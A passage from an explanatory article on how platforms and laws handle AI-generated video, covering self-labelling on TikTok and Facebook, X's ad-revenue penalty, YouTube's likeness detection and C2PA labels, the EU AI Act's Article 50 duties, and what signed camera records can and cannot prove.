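Platforms also ask people to label their own videos. TikTok requires visible labels on AI-made pictures and sound that depict realistic people or scenes, and has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Facebook also requires disclosure. But a count of labels doesn't show how many videos should have had one, and people who intend to deceive viewers are less likely to comply.

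In March 2026, X announced that creators who post AI-made videos of armed conflict without saying so would lose their share of advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. This gives people who post war footage for profit a reason to label AI-made videos. The rule has no effect on someone who earns nothing from X's adverts, such as a propagandist or a scammer who collects cryptocurrency, and it doesn't cover old footage or video game clips, which made up much of the false Ukraine material.

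YouTube lets people enrol their face in its likeness detection, which looks for videos that may contain an AI copy of it. They can then ask YouTube to remove those videos. This suits clips that stay online for months, but a scam stream may have ended and reappeared on another channel by the time someone has reviewed a match and sent a request. Face matching also can't help with a fake feed of a harbour, or with an invented person who resembles nobody.

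Since October 2024, YouTube has been able to label a video "captured with a camera" if the uploaded file has a suitable C2PA record, though PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) notes numerous caveats. Extending that label to signed live streams would help viewers more than another warning on fakes, because honest broadcasters want people to see the label.

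### What the law requires

Several governments have decided to make labels mandatory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets two relevant duties. Companies that provide AI generators must mark synthetic pictures, video and sound in a form that software can detect. People or organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The disclosure duty exempts purely personal use and is lighter for obviously artistic or satirical work.

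Both duties started on 2 August 2026, with a short extra period for generators already on the market. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so it covers a generated harbour that viewers would take for a real one, but not a looped recording, which is made without AI.

Critics argue that the law will miss the people who do the most harm, since they can use tools that add no mark. Some also fear that partial labelling will make unlabelled fakes more believable. Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA's faults fixed before governments write it into regulation, because a false "valid" result could be worse than no result.

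Supporters can point to the audits. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, told Indicator that its audit results show voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The AI Act also lets companies choose something better than C2PA, since it only requires marks to be effective, reliable and able to work across systems, as far as technically feasible.

The supporters are more convincing about ordinary reposts. YouTube's label on the fake World Cup ceremony did not carry over to the excerpt on TikTok. A watermark that survived copying could have warned more than a million viewers if the platform had checked for it. The critics are right about determined fraudsters with open-source software, and catching them requires other checks.

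### A true record of a false scene

Even a perfect signature can't verify what happened in front of the lens. If a camera with a secure key and an accurate clock films an actor weeping in a studio, the signed record will still give the correct device and time. Like attestation, a signature also can't distinguish a street from a screen showing one. Coded light doesn't reveal acting either, because staged and real scenes reflect it in the same way.

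A signature can make someone answerable for the video, though. If a broadcaster signs a staged scene, it can't easily claim later that the video came from an impostor, and reporters know whom to question. At Polmarrow, a signature from the harbour office would have shown who ran the channel, which was not stated on the office's website. If it had included a trustworthy time from the camera, it would also have exposed a ten-minute delay, but it would not have ensured that the camera was pointed at the harbour.
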